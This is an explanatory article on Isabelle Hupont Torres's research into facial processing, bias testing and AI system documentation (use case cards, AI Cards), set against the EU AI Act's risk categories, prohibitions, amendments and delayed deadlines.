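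The test came from a company, but its licence allows only non-commercial research, so companies cannot freely use it to check the products they sell. Regulators and buyers can learn more from NIST, which tests commercial systems and publishes the results but not the images. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across regions, ages and sexes.

### Following faces through a crowd

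Hupont Torres also worked at Herta on tracking, which means following the same face through a video. *Rank-based verification for long-term face tracking in crowded scenes* (Barquero, Hupont and Fernández, 2021) describes a system that starts with a fast tracker, which follows each face until someone blocks the view and starts a new track when a face reappears. The system then compares faces across these tracks and joins those that seem to belong to the same person, using a ranking rule to avoid false joins. Its tracks were up to 50% longer than those of competing trackers, though the team's new test set had only ten videos, totalling less than nine minutes. A tracker can label people with random numbers instead of names, but one that can recognise a stranger a minute later needs only a list of known faces to identify people.

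### Sixty uses of facial processing

At the JRC, Hupont Torres turned to how people use such systems. In *The landscape of facial processing applications* (2022), she and her co-authors looked for real uses and assessed each under the draft AI Act. The co-authors were Gómez and Songül Tolan of the JRC and Hatice Gunes, a specialist in affective computing at the University of Cambridge.

The team first used conference calls for papers to draw up a list of 12 technical tasks, such as face detection, lip reading and expression recognition. It then searched for papers on these tasks and found 37,194 from 2012 to 2021. Only 211 of them, or 0.6%, mentioned a final application and included an experiment, proof of concept or deployment. The team also searched the websites of 183 companies. It listed a use if at least three papers described it or one company had a related product on the market.

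This produced 60 applications: 20 in biometric identification, 7 in biometric categorisation (sorting people by traits such as age), 18 in emotion recognition and 15 others, such as counting people. An application could belong to several areas. Entertainment was the most common area, with 29 applications. The Act's category of identifying and categorising people had 27, and law enforcement had 24.

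Recognising important customers as they enter a shop or hotel was among the most widely sold forms of identification, but only one company offered identification to help people with visual impairments. Small and medium-sized firms made up 66% of the companies and contributed the most to socially useful applications.

The 60 applications are types of use, so the counts do not measure how many people each one affects. A product that one firm advertises and hardly anyone buys counts as much as a system that scans thousands of faces a day. The survey served its purpose, which was to find out what a law would have to cover.

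The legal risk level of face identification depended on its use. Hupont and colleagues generally placed identification at minimal risk when the person cooperates with the camera at close range. Attendance control could become high-risk if a school or employer used it to penalise people for being absent. Police use of the same matching technology to search a live crowd would be prohibited, with exceptions such as a search for a missing child. A search of recorded footage would be high-risk.

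The researchers also argued in the survey against judging systems by accuracy alone. Their example is a dummy gender classifier that labels every picture "man". It would be 74% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard dataset in which 74% of the images show men, but it would misclassify every woman. Averaging its accuracy for men with its accuracy for women would give 50%, the same as random guessing. The researchers note that even this measure leaves out people who are neither.

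They made a similar point about data. The draft Act required "error free" datasets, but more than half the labels were wrong in the original version of MS-Celeb-1M, a widely used collection of celebrity faces. WebFaces42M, a newer set that was cleaned automatically, had a noise level just under 10%, which could still mean about 4.2 million wrong labels. The adopted Act is more realistic and requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

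The study also acknowledges that tests such as DemogPairs cover only verification. The police uses that cause most concern involve identification, which compares one face with many candidates, and each comparison is another chance of a false match.

### What changed in the adopted law

The draft AI Act placed most emotion recognition under transparency rules, but Hupont and colleagues identified exceptions that could be high-risk, including its use in education, recruitment, policing and migration control. They warned that their risk levels might change with the Act's text, and those for emotion recognition later did.

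Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the adopted Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Veltmeijer and Gerritsen (2025) note in *Legal and ethical implications of AI-based crowd analysis* that lawmakers justified the prohibition by the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalizability" of such systems. Reliability and specificity are the conditions that psychologists set for reading an emotion from a face, so the scientific dispute over such readings directly affected the law.

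Elsewhere, emotion recognition is now generally high-risk. The table compares the study's reading with the final rules.

| Use | Draft, as the study read it | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone with a face | Minimal risk | Outside the high-risk rules for identification |
| Police search of a live crowd | Prohibited, with exceptions | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Police search of recorded footage | High-risk | High-risk |
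| Reading a job applicant's emotions | High-risk | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Reading shoppers' emotions | Transparency rules | High-risk |
| Detecting a tired driver | Emotion recognition, possibly high-risk | Not emotion recognition |

The last row differs because the study had counted driver monitoring and pain detection as emotion recognition, whereas the adopted Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion. Such systems may still have to meet product safety rules.

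The preamble also excludes the detection of an obvious expression or gesture, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The muscle-movement detector that Hupont Torres built in Paris could therefore grade a smile without counting as an emotion recognition system. If a manager used its output to decide which employees were unhappy, the prohibition would apply.

In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the prohibited practices. Only the courts can settle what the Act means. The Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace, so the prohibition covers job interviews. It interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly, so an employer cannot rely on them for general monitoring of stress or burnout. The prohibition stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track anger in its employees, but not in its customers.

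The guidelines also limit the prohibition to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, although the article itself has no such limit. Under this reading, an employer could analyse the emotional tone of typed messages. If an office used the Zaragoza chat program, the prohibition would cover its camera but not its text analysis. This distinction seems strange if the worry is that employers will misjudge how people feel, though it makes more sense if the worry is about employers watching people's bodies.

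The rules on identification changed less. The adopted Act still prohibits police from using real-time remote identification in public spaces, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent serious threats such as terrorist attacks, or to search for suspects in certain serious crimes. Police must normally get authorisation beforehand from a judge or an independent authority. The Act also prohibits using biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, with some exceptions for lawful datasets and policing. The draft had mostly placed such categorisation under transparency rules.

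The Act's high-risk duties were to apply later than its prohibitions. Most were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay.

### When is face recognition proportionate?

An exception in the law permits a search only if it is necessary and proportionate, which police must decide for each search. In *A framework for assessing proportionate intervention with face recognition systems in real-life scenarios* (2024), Hupont Torres, Gómez and Pablo Negri, a computer scientist in Buenos Aires, propose a way to weigh the use of face recognition to find specific people in crowded places.

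The first step is to describe where the cameras are, whom the police want to find and how many other people the system will scan. The next is to assess the security gain, which includes the harm that the wanted person could do, and the ethical cost, which includes the number of people scanned and the consequences for their rights. The framework then places the case on a graph with these two quantities as axes, so that a decision-maker can see whether the expected gain justifies the ethical cost.

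A football stadium is one of the settings that Negri and colleagues had in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police scan 40,000 spectators for 100 wanted people. If each comparison has a false match rate of 0.00003, the chance that an innocent spectator triggers an alert is

1 − (1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%,

which means about 120 false alerts. If the 100 people are planning an attack, the security gain could be very large. If they are banned for throwing bottles, it is much harder to justify stopping 120 innocent people and scanning everyone else.

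Unequal error rates make the ethical harm harder to judge. If a tenth of the spectators belonged to a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, they would trigger about 118 false alerts and the other 36,000 spectators about 108. That tenth would get more than half of the unwanted police attention. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the higher rate applies to every face on the list. Even so, an average error rate is not enough to estimate the harm, so tests like DemogPairs are useful to someone deciding whether to switch a system on.

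The framework makes officials state reasons that others can challenge, which is an improvement on just calling a search "proportionate". But security and rights have no common unit of measurement, so two officials could score the same stadium differently, and the graph cannot show which is right. An official who wants to use the system can also exaggerate the threat. Negri and colleagues tried the model on scenarios inspired by real deployments. Such trials can show that it gives sensible answers in familiar cases, but not that its scales are correct. They present the model as a support tool for decision-makers, and a favourable position on the graph would not make an otherwise illegal search lawful.

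## Documenting AI systems for the AI Act

By 2022, AI developers already had several standard ways to describe their work. Researchers at Google had introduced model cards, short reports on what a model does and how accurately. Others had proposed datasheets, which record a dataset's origin and contents. Neither suits a law whose rules depend on a system's intended purpose. The same object detector can spot pedestrians for a car or count people at a demonstration, and a regulator can't tell from its error rate which rules apply.

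In *Use case cards* (2024), Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues compared seven methods for documenting AI models, services and systems. Several covered intended use, but only in broad terms. None recorded the type of regulated product a system belonged to or whether the system was a safety component, and these facts can determine its risk level.

### From software diagrams to use case cards

Software engineers have long relied on use cases to describe what people do with a program without describing its code. A use case is one way people use a system to reach a goal. Engineers draw it in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation for diagrams of software and its users. They usually add a table that lists who starts the interaction, what triggers it, which steps lead to the goal and what happens if a step fails.

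Hupont and Gómez (2022), in *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language*, found that this table already covered most of what the draft Act required. They renamed four fields to match the law: "scope" became "intended purpose", "primary actor" became "user", "stakeholders and interests" became "target persons" and "open issues" became "misuses". They also added a field for application areas. They then filled in the table for a driver-attention monitor, a music recommender that predicts the listener's mood, and a camera that takes a picture only when everyone is smiling.

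Cameras with this feature were already on sale, and an office in Beijing had caused controversy by making its workers smile at an AI camera to open doors or print documents. In their table, Hupont and Gómez limit the camera to entertainment and rule out its use in workplaces, which they say keeps it out of the high-risk category for monitoring workers. That is a fair reading, because the law classifies a product by the purpose its provider states. Sales material counts as part of that stated purpose, so the provider could not then advertise the camera to employers, although an employer could still buy one.

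The 2024 paper turned this form into the use case card, which consists of a UML diagram and the table. In the diagram, a rectangle marks the system's limits, stick figures represent the people and other systems involved, and ovals represent functions, with the AI functions in blue. The table starts with the intended purpose, which the provider describes in two short texts on context and scope, along with any UN Sustainable Development Goals that the use supports. Most of the usual UML fields follow, and the last one, "open issues", now includes foreseeable misuses.

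Three further fields are there to settle the risk level.

| Field | What the provider enters | Relevance to the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Type of product | One of 20 types, including 18 that EU product laws may cover, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | AI in regulated products can be high-risk |
| Safety component | Yes or no | A "yes" can make the system high-risk |
| Application area | One or more areas, including those in the Act's Annex III, such as policing and education | The uses listed in Annex III are normally high-risk |

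The first two fields do not fully determine whether a system is high-risk. Under the product rules, AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must also pass a check by an outside body. In their preprint, Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2023) left out the outside check and treated every safety component as high-risk. The journal version includes this condition, but the card still has no field for it, so a "yes" means only that the system may be high-risk. On their card for driver monitoring, they rate the system high-risk because it is a safety component of a car, but the adopted Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars to separate vehicle laws.

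*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The new definition excludes AI that only assists users or makes a product more convenient.

### An app that describes a scene

The main worked example in the 2024 paper is a phone app for people with visual impairments. The user wears goggles connected to the phone and presses a button at the right temple to take a picture. The app detects objects and people, reads signs and compares faces with those of friends and relatives the user has registered. It then speaks a description, for instance that there are four people in the office and the one on the left is John.

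In the diagram, "identify people" appears as an extension of "detect people", which shows that the app could work without it. The diagram also includes the strangers in the picture, whom a designer might otherwise forget. In the table, the app is a software product and not a safety component. It has two application areas, social assistance and remote biometric identification. Only the second is high-risk, so Hupont and colleagues conclude that a provider who wants to sell the app as low-risk should remove face recognition.

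The wording of the adopted Act supports them. It defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The app identifies people by comparing their faces with a list of registered faces, which is a reference database even if it is short. John may have posed for his photograph on the list, but he is not actively involved when the user presses the button. Neither are the strangers, whose faces the app must also compare with the list to rule them out.

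The purpose of the rule supports their view less clearly. The Act's preamble justifies stricter treatment of these systems by their potential to process the data of large numbers of people, and a blind person checking whether a friend is in the room involves far fewer. The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's draft guidelines call for a narrow reading of these exemptions, and naming John does not fit any of them well. The system is therefore more likely to be classified as high-risk, even if that seems harsh.

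Removing face recognition takes the app out of this category, because counting four people doesn't identify any of them. Moving face recognition to a companion app might not, because according to another law firm, Hogan Lovells, the draft guidelines would treat AI components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision.

After the removal, users would no longer know that John is there. In the survey of 60 applications, only one company offered such a function, and a high-risk label may discourage other companies from offering one. The Act still allows high-risk systems, though, and the duties fall on the company. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties of professional users.

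The card is useful here because it puts the face recognition function and its legal category on the same page. However, a provider still has to decide whether the app performs remote biometric identification before choosing that entry from the list. The answer depends on whether the people identified take an active part, and the card has no field for recording this.

### How well the cards work

The cards came from a two-day workshop with six people: two policy experts with legal backgrounds and three scientific officers, all from the Commission, and an outside expert in UML and user experience. All six agreed that UML suited the Act, and they added the three risk fields. But four of them had prepared the workshop's opening UML tutorial, so their agreement is weak evidence.

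The team then sent a questionnaire to 11 scientists working on EU digital policy, who read three completed cards and rated them on five-point scales. Ease of understanding averaged 4.09 and the connection to the AI Act 4.18. Usefulness for assessing the risk level averaged 3.82, with answers ranging from "very little" to "to a great extent". Five of the 11 thought a field was missing, and three wanted to remove something. Some could not tell an "AI system" from a "use case", a distinction the method depends on.

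The gap between 3.82 and 4.09 is a total of three points across 11 answers. The 11 people all had experience with the AI Act, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share of people who miss a field could be anywhere from about 17% to 77%. The study did show that the card is confusing, but it cannot show that a small company with no lawyer would understand it.

The questionnaire collected opinions and did not test anyone's classification, so it also cannot establish that the cards lead to the right risk level. The paper still concludes that the method has proved useful to policymakers and providers, although it reports no providers among the participants. Hupont and colleagues planned a second round with providers and users. A better test would give companies the same product descriptions, provide some companies with a blank card and others with only the text of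 the Act, and compare their answers with those of independent lawyers.

### Systems with no single purpose

To fill in a use case card, a provider must be able to say what the system is for. But a general-purpose chatbot can help with a poem, a tax return or a medical worry. Its provider could write "answers questions" under scope, which would be true but too vague to be useful, or try to write a card for every use people might find.

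One reply draws on the paper's distinction between a model and its uses. The same language model can power an assistant for an online shop or one for a hospital. Each use gets its own card, with its own application area, and the model itself needs no card. This works well when a company builds a specific product on a general model. It also fits the adopted Act, under which anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider. An employer who sets up a chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore complete the card.

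The reply is less convincing for the chatbot itself, because its users choose a new purpose in each conversation. Lawmakers seem to have accepted that purpose alone is not enough. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that they added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and that the Act regulates these models according to their capabilities.

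The 2026 amendment moved the Act further from judging systems by their intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies even to a system with another purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator for artists could therefore be illegal even if all three risk fields on its card showed no problem. A careful provider might mention the danger under "open issues", but the card relies on the provider to foresee the danger and report it honestly.

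### Explanations, risk records and standards

Hupont Torres also co-authored related work on what else providers would have to document. The draft Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Some readers thought this would rule out "black boxes", models whose reasoning people cannot follow. Others thought providers could comply by using explainable AI, techniques that try to show why a model gave a particular answer.

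Cecilia Panigutti led a JRC paper on this dispute, *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), with Hupont Torres among the co-authors. They concluded that the draft Act relied on documentation and human oversight, and neither banned black boxes nor required explainable AI, whose techniques have serious limits. The adopted Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, which must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This goes further than the draft but still requires no particular technique, so the paper's main conclusion holds.

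If the law does not require a system to provide explanations, more depends on the provider's documentation. A use case card covers only a small part of that documentation. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposed a fuller summary that includes risk management. Delaram Golpayegani, of Trinity College Dublin, led the work, and Hupont Torres was the second of seven authors.

An AI Card has nine sections. The section on intended use lists the domain, the purpose, the AI capability, the organisation using the system and the people subject to it. Others cover the system's components, personal data, risks, quality, planned changes and certification. The section on human involvement records whether people take an active part and know that AI is being used. The use case card for the scene-describing app lacked this information.

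The example is Proctify, an invented product that monitors students by webcam during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. Its provider has found that it may be less accurate for students with darker skin and raise more false alarms for those who wear glasses. It also makes more mistakes about students whose disabilities affect their facial behaviour, and instructors may trust its alarms too readily. The provider's measures to reduce these risks include more diverse data, frequent testing and expert human supervisors.

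The one-page card only summarizes these risks so that companies can share it without revealing confidential details. As a result, a student may be unable to learn from the card that the system often fails for people with glasses.

The details can go into a second, machine-readable version. It stores facts as short statements that link two things, such as a system to a risk, or a risk to a measure against it. A program can then search many records for systems that list a discrimination risk but no measure against it. It can also update a record when the provider replaces a component, but it cannot check whether an entry is true or whether a measure works.

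Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed 23 master's students in data protection, law and AI, about 30% of whom held notable positions in public bodies, companies or charities. The students gave the framework 66.3 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, where the average is about 68. They leaned towards thinking people would need technical help to use it, and four saw no value in it for communicating with the public. As with the use case cards, the survey measured opinions of the format, not the quality of the documents providers would produce with it.

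Providers also need standards that turn the Act's general requirements into technical steps. A harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But according to Golpayegani and colleagues, the Commission's draft request did not include standards on documenting data, models or AI systems. Both kinds of card were attempts to help fill this gap.

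Josep Soler Garrido led two JRC reports on standards in 2023. Hupont Torres co-wrote *AI Watch: Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, which compared standards from the IEEE, an international engineering association, with the draft Act. She is not a listed author of the other, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, but *AI Cards* draws on its findings. The *Analysis* found that existing international standards on AI risk did not meet the Act's requirements. One of them treats risk as the effect of uncertainty and does not link it to harm to individuals, so a company could follow the standard closely and still overlook students whom its software wrongly accuses.

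### Uptake and deadlines

There is little evidence that anyone has adopted use case cards. In research, the clearest sign of their influence is *AI Cards*, which describes them as the only documentation method designed for the Act from the start. This is not independent support, because Hupont Torres worked on both. In 2022 she and Gómez planned to put the 60 facial processing applications into a shared catalogue of use cases. In 2024 the team had published five cards, and an online registry was still planned.

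The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 there was only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The Commission has drafted a questionnaire to help some users of high-risk systems assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights, as it announced in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. There is no clear evidence that the questionnaire or the standard draws on either card. The cards may have a better chance of being used in the simplified documentation form that the Act requires the Commission to create for small firms, since these were the companies that the workshop participants most hoped to help.

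Companies have had little reason to hurry, because the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union adopted the postponement on 8 July 2026, citing the late standards among its reasons. The postponement came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties were due to start. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
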